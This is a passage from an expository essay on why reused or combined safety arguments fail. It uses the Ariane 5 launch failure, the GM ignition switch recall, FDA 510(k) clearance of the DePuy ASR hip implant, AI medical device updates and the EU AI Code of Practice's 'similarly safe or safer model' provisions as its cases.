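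Gérard Le Lann, a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, argued soon after the accident that identical backups are a sound solution only if the engineers can show that no single fault will disable all of them. Otherwise, he said, they need units of different designs. Different designs would probably have helped, but two teams working from the same incomplete specification could still have made the same mistake.

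### The failure in order

The times in this table count from the command to ignite the main engine.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 | Flight mode begins, and the alignment software keeps running |
| About 7 | The rocket lifts off |
| 36.7 | The horizontal bias overflows in the backup unit, which shuts down |
| About 36.75 | The active unit shuts down for the same reason |
| Immediately afterwards | The main computer treats the active unit's error message as flight data and swings the nozzles to their limits |
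| 39 | The rocket is flying at an angle of more than 20 degrees to the airflow, the boosters break away, and the self-destruct system fires |

The software was converting the horizontal bias from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. When the active unit failed, the main computer could not switch to the backup, because the backup had already stopped. The main computer then ordered a large correction for a change of direction that had not happened.

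Searchers recovered both units from the swamp and savanna near the launch pad, and investigators read the data stored in them. Investigators also ran the software on the ground with the actual flight's trajectory, and it failed in the same way, so the technical cause is well established.

Ariane 5's horizontal velocity built up five times as fast as Ariane 4's. This made the first step of the overflow argument false, although everything the engineers knew about Ariane 4 remained true. The overflow then made the first step of the shutdown argument false, because the exception came from a design error rather than a hardware fault. Both units had the same software error and were on the same rocket, so they failed within a twentieth of a second of each other.

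The two arguments had also depended on each other before the flight. Treating every exception as a hardware fault was reasonable only if design errors could not cause one, and for the horizontal bias, the overflow argument was the reason to believe they could not. The shutdown rule also made it much more dangerous to leave a variable unprotected, because an error in a calculation that nobody needed could stop the whole unit. The board noted that the overflow alone would not have destroyed the rocket, since the units could have kept sending their best estimates of its direction.

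Le Lann identified another unstated assumption, that a failed unit would stop sending data. Instead, the active unit sent a diagnostic message that the main computer interpreted as flight data. He pointed out that if failed units may send wrong data, two units cannot handle even one failure, because the main computer cannot determine which one is correct. Three are needed, so that the two working units can outvote the failed one. He conceded that a third unit would not have saved this flight.

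The board attributed the shutdown rule to the Ariane programme's culture of preparing only for random hardware failures. Colin O'Halloran, a member of the board, recalled in Welcome to the Jungle's *The Ariane 5 Failure* (2020) that many people on the project had come from Ariane 4, which relied more on hardware. Switching to an identical spare works well when a part is worn or broken. For software, the board recommended that engineers instead assume it is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct.

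### Why the tests and reviews missed it

The supplier tested the units rigorously against heat, vibration and other physical conditions, in some respects beyond what Ariane 5 required. But nobody tested them with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. The project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the supplier had no requirement to test against. A realistic test was possible on the ground, using a turntable to rotate the unit and artificial signals to replace the accelerometer readings, and according to Lions it would have exposed the fault.

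Engineers at another site ran many simulations of the complete flight, with the right trajectory and much of the real equipment. They did not include the real inertial reference units. The original plan was to connect them and feed them simulated signals, but in 1992 the project decided to use software models of the units instead. It had four reasons:

- The units should already count as fully qualified from their own tests.
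- The test electronics could not produce signals that were precise enough.
- Engineers could simulate the failure of a unit only with a model.
- The real units worked in steps of one millisecond and the simulator in steps of six, which made them hard to connect.

The board accepted these reasons as technically valid but saw a definite risk in relying on the units' separate qualification or their record on Ariane 4. The unit tests ran the real software but did not include the new trajectory, which was covered only in flight simulations that left out the real software. As with other combined arguments, the two levels of testing were each useful, but passing both did not show that the software would work on this trajectory.

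The reviews had a different weakness. The reason for leaving the three variables unprotected was not in the source code and was hard to find among the project's many documents. The board described it as obscured from outside reviewers, though not on purpose. Partners at several contractual levels had jointly approved the decision, which may have made each less likely to question it later. One of the board's 14 recommendations was to have outside reviewers examine "the substance of arguments, rather than check that verifications have been made."

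### Competing diagnoses

The board blamed specification and design errors in the software, which inadequate analysis and testing had failed to catch. Nuseibeh (1997), in *Ariane 5*, collected other explanations he had heard and found that specialists tended to see a failure of their own methods. Programmers blamed the unhandled exception, and designers blamed the rule that let it stop a healthy processor. Requirements engineers pointed to the alignment software that no longer met any requirement, test engineers to the missing tests, and project managers to the poor review process. A colleague of Nuseibeh's observed that the people offering these explanations were all researchers, and that practitioners were much less eager to accept the blame.

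Nuseibeh considered all of these explanations valid and added another, poor risk management. In his view, the decision to leave the variable unprotected was right when the designers made it but became wrong when the requirements changed, so someone should have reviewed it at that point. A second review would have helped even if the original analysis was weaker than he assumed.

Le Lann rejected the diagnosis of a software error. The storage needed for the horizontal bias depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, which is a question of physics that programmers cannot answer by themselves. He argued that if a special-purpose chip had done the same conversion with the same limit, the rocket would still have been lost, and the board would have called it a hardware error. He wanted system engineers to state the whole problem, including the range of each external input, and to prove that the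 design solves it before anyone writes code. This would have required someone to ask for Ariane 5's velocity, and the proof would have been reliable only if the answer was correct.

Sources disagree about whether this was a case of reused software. Ladkin (2005), in *Ariane notes*, drew on a later paper by O'Halloran to argue that it was not. An earlier version of the system had mechanical gyroscopes and code written in assembly language. When laser gyroscopes replaced the mechanical ones, engineers rewrote the software in Ada and kept a calculation that made little sense for the new equipment. On this account, the project reused an old requirement but not the old code. This changes the history of the error more than its effect, since the board reported that practically the same rewritten software was flying on Ariane 4.

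ESA could act without choosing between these diagnoses. In *Ariane 501* (1996), the agency announced that the alignment software would stop after lift-off, that a unit would no longer shut down its processor when it detected a fault, and that tests would feed real trajectories to the unit's electronics. The first change would have prevented this overflow, and the second would also protect against unforeseen exceptions.

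### Would a software contract have prevented it?

The best-known dispute began when Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) described the accident as a "reuse specification error" in *Design by Contract*. The software could handle only a limited range of values, but the code did not state the limit. They proposed giving each reusable piece of code a contract that specifies what must be true before it runs (the precondition) and what it guarantees afterwards. Here the precondition would have been that the horizontal bias must not exceed a stated maximum.

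Jézéquel and Meyer thought that stating this precondition would probably have prevented the accident. A test might have triggered a check of the precondition, although they accepted that the limit on processor load would probably have ruled out running the check during flight. They mainly expected reviewers to notice the conflict by comparing the precondition with Ariane 5's requirements. They did not blame poor management, because the project had careful procedures.

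Ken Garlington, who developed flight-control software at Lockheed Martin, disagreed in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (1997). He broke the prediction into steps, each of which could have failed. The designers thought an overflow was very unlikely, so they might not have written the precondition, or they might have written it wrongly. Jézéquel and Meyer's example took a whole number as input, but the real error occurred while the software was converting a floating-point number into a whole number. The example also set no lower limit, so a large negative value would have passed.

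Even a correct precondition would have helped only if it had been read by someone able to see that Ariane 5 would violate it. The supplier knew the software, but another company was responsible for the whole rocket, and the supplier's specification did not include the trajectory. A reviewer with hundreds of such statements to check might not have questioned an omission that all the partners had agreed on. Garlington also noted that an integrated test would have revealed the fault without any change to the code. Jézéquel later replied that he and Meyer had intended something much less ambitious than Garlington supposed.

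Meyer went further in an online discussion quoted in Garlington's *Re: Critique of Ariane 5 paper* (1997), calling contracts a necessary condition for avoiding more failures like Ariane's. Robert Dewar, another participant, replied that the argument showed at best that a contract might have been sufficient. Dewar was right about the logic, because a realistic test would have been another way to find the fault.

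The board's report gives some support to both sides. The board recommended realistic tests, as Garlington did, but it also said that every critical device should come with a declaration of its limits, and that this would have helped to identify the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. Such a declaration is close to a contract, except that it would be in the specification, where the rocket's system engineers were more likely to read it. They would still have had to compare the declared limit with the trajectory, which the partners had left out of the specification.

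## The General Motors ignition switch

The Ariane 5 specification left out the relevant limit. General Motors (GM) did specify a limit for the ignition switch in its small cars, but one of its engineers approved a switch that didn't meet it. If the key slipped while the car was moving, the driver lost engine power, power steering and the airbags.

Cassano and colleagues use this switch as their example from the car industry. They relied on press reports from March to May 2014, before two fuller accounts came out. One is *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014), by a lawyer whom GM hired to find out why the recall had taken so long. The other, attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015), is a statement of facts that GM admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors.

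### How a key could switch off the airbags

Inside the switch, a spring pushes a small pin, the detent plunger, into a notch that holds the key in the Run position. GM's specification required a torque, or turning force, of at least 15 newton-centimetres (N-cm) to move the key from Run to Accessory, the position for using some of the electrics with the engine off. McSwain Engineering (2014), whose slides are in the record of a congressional hearing, measured 9.24 N-cm on a switch from 2005 and 17.57 N-cm on the later replacement part. If a key ring pulled on the key three centimetres from the axis it turns on, a weight of about 300 grams would be enough to turn the 2005 switch, while a switch that just met the specification would need about 500 grams.

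When the key slipped into Accessory while the car was moving, the engine stopped and the driver lost power steering and power brakes. The module that detects a crash and fires the airbags also lost power. According to General Motors' *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Front Airbag Non-Deployment* (2014), the driver's knee or the weight of the keys might turn the switch, and the crashes typically involved a car leaving the road or hitting something small just before a bigger impact. The first jolt could therefore turn the key and disable the airbags just before the bigger impact.

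### Two arguments that defeated each other

The design depended on two arguments, reconstructed here from what GM's engineers did and what people later said about it:

| | Airbag argument | Stall argument |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | The airbags can be off in Accessory | A switch that slips into Accessory is a nuisance, not a danger |
| Reason | An airbag that fires in a parked car can injure people | A driver whose engine stops can still steer to the roadside |
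| Assumption | A car in Accessory is parked | The driver loses nothing else that matters for safety |
| Defeater | The key can slip into Accessory at full speed | The airbags are off in Accessory |

The airbag argument failed because the switch's low torque meant that a car in Accessory might be travelling at 100 kilometres an hour. The stall argument failed because the airbag argument had concluded that the airbags could be off in Accessory. Each team could have defended its reasoning about its own part of the car, as could the two teams in the hospital room.

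The stall argument was weak even without the airbags. The manager responsible for the Cobalt's performance thought that a sudden loss of power steering and brakes might be dangerous, and he wanted a repair whatever it cost. He was not thinking of the airbags, and his colleagues overruled him. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014) adds that GM had lost a court case in 1976 over whether a fault that stopped the engine was a safety defect. However, the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) agreed with GM in 2005 that stalls were not necessarily safety issues.

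GM later contradicted the stall argument. In March 2010 it recalled Cobalts for an unrelated steering fault and, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, acknowledged that losing power steering was a safety defect on its own. The ignition switch also caused a loss of power steering, but GM did not recall the cars for that. Nine days after the recall, a woman in Georgia died in a Cobalt whose key was in the Accessory position, and her family's lawyer argued that the switch had made her lose control.

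### From a failed test to a recall

The main dates, from the facts that GM admitted, are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2001 | GM sets the torque limit, and early versions of the switch repeatedly fail the test |
| 2002 | The engineer in charge of the switch approves it anyway, and it goes on sale in the Saturn Ion |
| July 2004 | An Ion driver dies in a crash in which the airbags do not deploy |
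| March 2005 | GM closes its first engineering inquiry into the stalls without changing anything |
| April 2006 | The same engineer authorises a longer plunger for new cars and keeps the old part number |
| May 2012 | Tests at a scrapyard confirm low torque in most of the older cars |
| February 2014 | GM announces the first recall |

The supplier had warned the engineer that meeting the torque limit would put pressure on other parts of the switch, raise costs and cause delay. The engineer replied that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and told the supplier to carry on. He was weighing the torque against the switch's electrical performance and production schedule, all of which concerned only the switch.

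American law gives a car maker five working days to report a safety defect after identifying it. GM admitted that some of its staff knew about the link to the airbags by the spring of 2012, about 20 months before it told the regulator. NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014) imposed a $35 million penalty for late reporting, and GM forfeited $900 million in its settlement with prosecutors. The first recall covered about 700,000 cars. The total reached 2.59 million, according to Bloomberg (2015).

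Sources disagree on the number of deaths. GM has acknowledged 15, all in crashes where the switch may have contributed to the failure of a front airbag. Bloomberg reported at least 124 deaths linked to the switch. Some of the difference may come from GM's definition, which excludes any crash in which the driver lost control but no front airbag should have fired. The Center for Auto Safety complained that treating the switch purely as an airbag defect reduced the number of victims counted and GM's liability. GM's compensation programme, run by the mediator Kenneth Feinberg, had awarded hundreds of millions of dollars by September 2015.

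### Checking the 2015 account

Cassano and colleagues guessed that the airbag software requirements "most likely" assumed a stationary car whenever the key was in Accessory. They were right about the design's purpose. Weinstein and Wild, in *The General Motors Cobalt ignition failure case study*, draw on Valukas's report and explain that GM deliberately designed the airbags so that, in most circumstances, they would not deploy in Off or Accessory and injure people in parked cars. But the mechanism may have been simpler than a software rule, because the facts GM admitted describe a crash-sensing module that lost power. A reviewer who read only the software requirements might therefore not have found the assumption there.

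Their history of the plunger is wrong. The plunger was too weak from the first production cars in 2002, and the engineer knew that the switch did not meet its specification. GM's 2006 change to the plunger was the repair. The Center for Auto Safety reports that both the short plunger and the long one dated from 2001. They write that GM began the 2006 change to address the problem, but they then treat it as the change that went wrong, because they believe the engineers concentrated on meeting the switch's specification and overlooked the rest of the car.

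With this correction, the switch is no longer an example of a part that met its own specification but endangered the whole car. Cars built after the repair met the torque limit and seemed not to have the airbag failures that GM's investigators were studying. Enforcing an existing requirement for one component would probably have prevented most of the harm, without any analysis of the whole car.

Accounts also differ on whether the repair was documented. Weinstein and Wild write that the engineer failed to document it and told no one. GM later admitted that it had an internal record of the change, that other engineers knew about it, and that one of them mentioned it in a note in March 2007. But the engineer left the part number the same, against GM's normal practice, so nobody could tell the two switches apart without opening them.

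Two parts of this history support Cassano and colleagues' argument better than the example they chose. The first is GM's reuse of the switch. In March 2002 the engineer recommended by email that the Cobalt use the same switch as the Ion, and GM agreed. The Cobalt, and later several other models, therefore had the same known shortfall.

The other is the repair itself, a local change that misled people working elsewhere. Investigators could not understand why the airbags failed in older Cobalts and not in newer ones. Because the part number had not changed, all these cars appeared to have the same switch, which seemed to rule out the switch as the explanation. When an investigator asked the engineer in 2012 about changes to the switch, he denied that there had been any relevant ones. Valukas (2014), in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, told the Senate that GM's staff understood what had happened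 only in 2013, after an expert hired by a plaintiff's lawyer took the switches apart. The repair had made new cars safer, but it also meant that people could no longer infer from the shared part number that old cars had the same switch.

GM was slower to apply a warning from one model to another than it had been to reuse the part. It left the Ion out of the first recall. Some staff justified this by citing differences in the car's electronics and switch position, while others blamed an error in collecting the Ion's crash data. The Ion's crash module also could not record anything after it lost power, whereas the Cobalt's could record that the key was in Accessory. The fault therefore kept some evidence from being recorded in the model where it first appeared. GM added the Ion to the recall later that month, after criticism in the press.

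### Why "customer convenience" hid the link

In 2004 GM's engineers classified the stalls as a matter of "customer convenience", so any repair had to make business sense. Its cost would hardly have mattered if they had classified the stalls as a safety defect. An engineering presentation that later became public, General Motors' *GMX001 Lock Module Detent in RUN* (2014), priced one possible fix at about 28 cents a car plus $152,145 for tooling, with a wait of about a year. GM turned down every proposal as too slow, too expensive and only partly effective. It could raise all these objections without anyone listing what stopped working with the switch in Accessory.

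The label is only part of the explanation. Valukas told the Senate that the engineers concentrated on cost because they had failed to understand the hazard. On this account, their misunderstanding led to the label, which then gave people less reason to look further. Some of the people whose job was to look for the link between the stalls and the airbags missed it. One review committee included engineers from across the vehicle so that they could recognise effects on other functions. According to Valukas, a presentation to that committee in March 2005 listed two possible "Best Solutions", and neither improved the switch. That summer, GM's product investigators took the stalls to the first stage of the recall process and asked directly whether they were a safety problem. Nobody there seems to have realised that the airbags were off too.

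The information was available inside the company. Some employees had understood by 2001 that turning the key to Accessory disabled the airbags, and a notice to dealers in February 2005 warned of "Loss of Electrical Systems". To connect the two, a reader only had to remember that airbags are electrical, an ordinary fact that was easy to overlook.

Other labels also scattered the evidence. GM left the word "stall" out of a bulletin to dealers later in 2005, so a dealer who searched for that word would not find the bulletin. GM admitted that it did this deliberately to avoid attracting the regulator's attention. The Center for Auto Safety points out that the regulator's system for reporting deaths and injuries had no code for ignition switches. After a woman and her daughter's Ion stalled and rising water swept them off the road, GM filed the case under "Engine and Engine Cooling".

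A Wisconsin state trooper connected the ignition switch to the airbags' failure to deploy within a few months. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) describes how he examined a Cobalt in which two teenagers had died in October 2006 and found the switch in Accessory and the airbags undeployed. He then found five complaints to the regulator about Cobalts that had stalled on the road, and a GM bulletin about the switch. A university team reached the same conclusion in 2007. GM had a copy of the trooper's report in its files that year, but none of the engineers investigating the switch said they had read it. The trooper had the advantage of starting with a wreck, where he could see both the switch and the airbags without needing to know beforehand that they were related.

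### Would a written safety case have revealed it?

Aerossurance's *GM Ignition Switch Debacle* blames the misclassification on an inadequate assessment of the whole system. A written safety case would have helped if it had made GM justify switching the airbags off. GM would have had to state that a car in Accessory is not moving, and a reviewer could have asked what kept a moving car out of Accessory. The answer was the torque of the switch, so the failed tests of 2001 would have undermined the safety case for the airbags, and the switch engineer could not reasonably have treated the failures as his own problem.

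The reviewer might well not have asked in 2001, because "a car in Accessory is parked" sounds obviously true and no customer had yet driven a car with this switch. By 2005 the assumption was much harder to defend, since every driver who had reported a stall on the road had provided a counterexample. Two of GM's safety executives produced another in June 2005, when they drove a Cobalt and found that a knee could easily turn the key. If GM had written the assumption down and made someone responsible for comparing it with drivers' reports, that person would probably have found the link by then.

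This depends on people acting on what they read. The engineer approved the switch despite a written limit and a failed test, and he might have ignored a written assumption too. A safety case would have helped even less after spring 2012, because by then the people delaying the recall already knew that the switch could disable the airbags.

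## Approval by similarity: hip implants, AI medical devices and AI models

General Motors could decide by itself to reuse the Ion's switch in the Cobalt. An American company that wants to sell a new medical device often needs a regulator's permission, but it can usually get this by showing that the device is similar to one already on the market. Reusing safety arguments is therefore official policy. If the old device was acceptable, a new one that is similar enough should be too. That inference can fail, as it did for an all-metal hip implant from DePuy, a company owned by Johnson & Johnson. The European Union has since adopted a related rule for AI models.

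### How substantial equivalence works

Under section 510(k) of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer notifies the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at least 90 days before it plans to sell a device and names a predicate, a legally marketed device for comparison. If the FDA finds the new device "substantially equivalent" to the predicate, the manufacturer may sell it. According to the FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), reviewers consider whether the device has a new intended use and whether any difference in technology raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. They may also ask for performance data, occasionally from patients.

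Congress created the system in 1976, along with three classes of device. Class I is for low-risk devices such as toothbrushes, and class II includes infusion pumps (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013, *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*). Class III is for high-risk devices, which Congress intended to go through premarket approval, the only route that requires clinical data. Premarket approval requires the manufacturer to show that the device itself is safe and effective, not just that it resembles another one.

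But many high-risk devices were already on sale in 1976. Congress let those types, and later devices equivalent to them, use 510(k) until the FDA either moved them to a lower class or issued a rule requiring premarket approval. In 1990 Congress told the FDA to set a schedule for making these decisions. In December 2012, 19 types of class III device could still use the easier 510(k) route, including metal-on-metal hips.

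The insulin pump with the new sealed casing would be a typical candidate for 510(k). Its manufacturer could name the old pump as the predicate, and the reviewer would concentrate on the casing. That would be sensible as long as someone also asked how the casing affects the alarm.

### Why similarity does not carry along a chain

Equality is transitive: if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. Similarity is not. Suppose that two devices count as similar when some measurement x differs between them by no more than d. In a chain of devices where each is similar to the one before, the limit on the difference between the original and the nth successor is

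|xₙ − x₀| ≤ n × d

The total change over n steps can therefore be n times as large as the largest permitted step. If a line of hip implants starts with a 28-millimetre ball and each new model has a ball 5% larger than the last, the fourteenth new model has a ball of about 55 millimetres. That is almost twice the original size, although no reviewer saw a change of more than 5%.

"No less safe than" is transitive, so comparing safety directly would avoid the problem if people could measure safety exactly. Suppose that 3% of patients with the original implant need a second operation within five years, and that each new model raises the previous model's rate by a tenth, which is too little for an ordinary study to detect. After 15 new models the rate is 3% × 1.1¹⁵, or about 12.5%. Real products also improve, so such a steady decline in safety is unlikely, but the comparisons would not prevent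 it.

To support a claim of safety, a chain of clearances needs evidence that the first device is safe and that if any device in the chain is safe, the next one is too. A mathematical proof by induction has the same two parts. Small differences that add up are a problem with the second part. The DePuy hip had a problem with the first part as well.

### What the FDA cleared

In a total hip replacement, a ball on a stem in the thigh bone turns inside a cup fixed to the pelvis. DePuy's ASR system, which the FDA cleared in August 2005, had a ball and a cup made of the same cobalt-chrome alloy. The cup was a single piece with no separate liner, and the balls came in sizes from 39 to 55 millimetres.

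DePuy Orthopaedics' *510(k) Summary* (2005) named three predicates: the company's own Pinnacle metal-on-metal cup liners, a metal joint from Wright Medical, and an older set of DePuy heads and adapter sleeves. It based the claim of equivalence on similarities in design, material and intended use, and included no test results.

At least two of the three predicates for DePuy's all-metal hip were also metal-on-metal products. The reviewers did not have to decide whether metal could safely replace plastic, because the FDA had already cleared other all-metal hips. Cassano and colleagues, who use this implant as their medical example, mistakenly write that DePuy compared it with a predecessor made of metal and plastic, which would make the new material the small change that was overlooked.

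DePuy then developed the ASR XL, which the FDA cleared in July 2008 without a clinical study. Innolitics, which republishes FDA records, lists seven predicates for it. These were not independent of each other, because one was the ASR system of 2005 and two others were products that DePuy had already used to justify that system.

Another weakness was that no earlier device had combined the ASR XL's surface, metal-on-metal joint and head sizes. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), from a society for regulatory specialists, reports that each feature resembled that of some predicate, although the ASR XL's heads were larger. Ardaugh and his co-authors called this a "split predicate".

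The hospital room problem can also occur inside a single product. Experience with one hip implant may show that a large ball is satisfactory, and experience with another may show that metal can turn against metal, but neither shows how much metal a large ball will shed inside a metal cup.

### Ninety-five ancestors

Using FDA files and freedom-of-information requests, Ardaugh and colleagues traced the ancestry of the ASR XL back through more than five decades and 95 devices, including 52 cups or cup components and 15 heads and sleeves. These devices form a family tree in which one device can have seven parents, so the longest line of descent must have been much shorter than 95 steps.

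The tree ended in three metal-on-metal hips used before 1976: the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. According to the passage RAPS quotes, manufacturers had discontinued all three long before 2008 because patients needed revision, a further operation to repair or replace the implant, far more often than with other hips. If the ASR XL was equivalent to these devices, that was a reason to worry about its safety.

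Cassano and colleagues drew a different lesson from the 95 devices. They thought it reasonable to assume that the combined effect of many design changes had created a new hazard, even with impeccable evidence at the start. This may be part of the explanation, but the ancestry does not establish it, because the evidence at the start was far from impeccable. Identifying which change caused the harm would also require failure rates for the intermediate devices, not just a list of predicates.

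### The failure and what a trial might have found

In September 2008, two months after the American clearance, the Australian registry of joint replacements reported that patients with the device needed revision surgery at a high rate. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales put the rate at about 13% after five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. Metal was wearing off the joint and entering the surrounding tissue and the blood, which caused some patients severe pain.

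DePuy withdrew the ASR XL in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand". The worldwide recall began on 23 August 2010, according to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2011). For people who already had the implant, a recall could mean monitoring or another operation.

Ardaugh and his co-authors think a clinical trial might have revealed the problem, because the difference from conventional hips was already visible in the Australian registry after nine months. A rough calculation supports them. A trial with only about 110 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between revision rates of 13% and 3%. But those are the rates after five years. The gap was smaller earlier, so a shorter trial would have needed more patients.

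Premarket approval, the stricter process, would not have guaranteed such a trial either. Redberg, a cardiologist and the paper's senior author, told UCSF (2013) that it does not always involve randomised trials. She wanted both premarket approval and randomised trials.

### Forty years to close one exception

In August 2001, before the FDA cleared any version of the ASR, a panel of its advisers recommended that metal-on-metal hips stay in class III because there was too little information to write special safety requirements for them. FDA's *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval* (2016) cites this meeting in support of the order that ended the exception. The agency proposed the order in January 2013 and issued it in February 2016. Manufacturers then had until 18 May 2016, almost exactly 40 years after Congress created the exception, to apply for premarket approval or stop selling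 the devices.

In May 2011, the FDA ordered manufacturers to study patients who already had metal-on-metal hips, including the metal levels in their blood. In its 2016 order, the FDA rejected a request to set a standard for those levels, because nobody had established a definite connection between them and what happened to patients. So even after the recall, it would have been hard to replace the clinical evidence with a simple measurement.

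A manufacturer could also cite as a predicate a device that another company had voluntarily recalled, unless the FDA had formally removed it from the market or a court had found it adulterated or misbranded. Jeffrey Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, said in 2012 that the law obliged his agency to accept such predicates. In safety-case terms, someone had found a defeater for the old device's safety, but that defeater did not automatically count against devices whose clearance depended on the old device.

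The FDA restricted split predicates in its July 2014 guidance. Bierman and Buenafe, in *Medical Device Update*, describe them as unacceptable under the new policy and note further limits on using several predicates at once. But the agency used the term more narrowly than Ardaugh and his co-authors did. As MassDevice reported, the ban applies to combining predicates with different intended uses. The ASR XL took its features from products with the same intended use, hip replacement, so this ban alone would probably not have stopped it.

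### The case for 510(k), and the case against

The argument for the route is that it saves effort when little has changed. RAPS explains that a company can rely more on the predicate's safety record and less on new clinical evidence, so the reviewer is free to examine the differences. A syringe with a slightly longer handle does not need a five-year trial. Requiring one for every change would delay improvements, and the delay can harm patients who must keep using the older product. Cassano and colleagues accept the general argument for saving effort, since they do not want engineers to start again after every change.

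The predicate's record can also be better evidence than a new trial. A trial of a few hundred people is unlikely to reveal a fault that affects one patient in 10,000, whereas use by a million people may well have revealed it. But this helps only if someone collected the record and the new device is similar in the respects that matter for that fault.

The Institute of Medicine, which advised the American government on health, reviewed the route at the FDA's request. Its 2011 report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health*, concluded that comparing a device with a predicate could not establish that it was safe and effective, because nobody had tested most of the original predicates for safety and effectiveness. The report did not claim that devices already on the market were generally unsafe. It recommended replacing 510(k) with a new system that combined checks before sale with better monitoring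 afterwards, but the FDA chose to reform the route instead.

Part of this dispute is about what a clearance means. Ardaugh and his co-authors say it means only that a device is no less safe and effective than its predicate. FDA maintains that its reviewers must also determine what safety and effectiveness issues the new device presents, and which controls would address them. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a careful reviewer may learn a lot about the device, but a company can get clearance without showing that the predicate was safe.

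American courts have treated the two routes differently for a similar reason. The FDA's 2016 order summarises two Supreme Court cases about whether federal regulation prevents patients from suing under state law. In 1996 the court allowed claims about the design of a device cleared through 510(k), because the review had not required that design. In 2008 it blocked claims about a device with premarket approval, which the manufacturer had to build almost exactly as the FDA had approved.

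### AI-enabled medical devices

By the end of 2024 the FDA had listed about 1,000 AI-enabled medical devices, and roughly 97% of them had reached the American market through 510(k). Many help radiologists read scans.

In a 2023 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger traced the predicates of AI medical devices that the FDA had cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of the devices had a direct predicate without any AI. The task that the AI performed often changed between a predicate and the device that followed it, especially in radiology.

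A hypothetical chain of three programs shows why a change of task matters. The first measures a tumour that a radiologist has already found. The second marks possible tumours, and the third uses the same kind of marking to decide which scans a radiologist should read first. All three analyse the same scans, and each is a plausible extension of the previous one. But a radiologist can see that a measurement is wrong and correct it. If the third program misses a tumour, the scan goes to the end of the queue, and a radiologist may not look at it for days.

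The study found few recalls that might have involved the AI itself. This is mildly reassuring, but recalls are a poor measure of how often such software fails. The trouble with the ASR XL became known because two countries kept registries of hip replacements and surgeons knew when they had to operate again. A doctor who misses a tumour after using AI software may never learn of it, and one who does may not connect the mistake with a particular version of the software.

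### Approving changes in advance

Frequent updates are another problem for AI software. A manufacturer may want to retrain its program several times a year as it collects new scans, and filing a new 510(k) each time would be slow. In December 2022 Congress authorised predetermined change control plans, which let the FDA approve specified future changes together with the original device. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If it keeps to the plan, it can release the changes without another submission.

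Suppose that a program detects 92% of strokes on brain scans. A plan could allow the manufacturer to retrain it on scans from more hospitals, provided that every new version still detects at least 90% of the strokes in a fixed test set and raises no more false alarms than the original. The fixed minimum prevents a series of small declines from adding up to a large one. If each version only had to come within one percentage point of the previous one, ten updates could reduce the figure from 92% to 82%.

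The 2022 law contains another protection against chains. If a manufacturer changes a device under such a plan, only the version that the FDA originally cleared or approved can serve as the predicate for a new device. A version with several years of updates therefore cannot become the starting point for the next comparison.

These protections still depend on the test. If the manufacturer repeatedly adjusts its program and checks it against the same scans, the program may end up working better on those scans than on others. The test set may also stop resembling the patients, for example when hospitals buy new scanners. The program would then keep passing while its performance on the wards declined. The manufacturer therefore needs to state the conditions under which the minimum score applies, and someone has to check that they still hold. In a hospital, the software's users do some of this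 checking.

### "Similarly safe or safer" AI models

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models pose a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, gives these companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that follow it must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

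The Code lightens some duties for a "similarly safe or safer model". The company compares one version of its model with a "safe reference model", separately for each risk. There is a reasonable case for lightening these duties. The experts who led the drafting had assumed that the Code's duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. But in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the Code, they warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the training computation at which the law presumes a systemic risk. Many of those will be weaker than models already in use, and testing each as though it were the most advanced would waste the time of the few people qualified to do it.

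To serve as a reference for a given risk, a model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code's publication, or the company has completed the full risk assessment for it, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office.
- The company knows enough about it. For another company's model, this can include access to the model's parameters, the numbers that training produces.
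- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three more:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause that kind of harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference on any of the relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
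- No known difference in its design, capabilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards is likely to increase the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to expect an increase.

A company that meets these conditions gains the following:

| Normal duty | What changes for a similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|
| Independent outside experts test the model as part of the full risk assessment | The company can omit this for the risk in question |
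| The company gives outside experts free access to the model after release | The company can omit this for the risk in question |
| The company updates its report on its most capable models at least every six months | The regular update is unnecessary if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Where necessary, the company publishes a summary of its report | The company need not publish one |

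The company must still run its own evaluations, judge whether the risks are acceptable, report serious incidents and send the AI Office a report explaining how both models meet the conditions. If the model's abilities or uses later change enough to undermine the original justification, the company must update the report without waiting for a deadline.

### Whether the Code blocks a chain of small changes

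The conditions allow a model that qualified by similarity to become the reference for the next one. Such a model has still gone through the risk assessment, except for the parts that the rule removes, and the AI Office has its report. European Commission rules do not require outside experts to have tested a reference model, or every successor to be compared with the same one.

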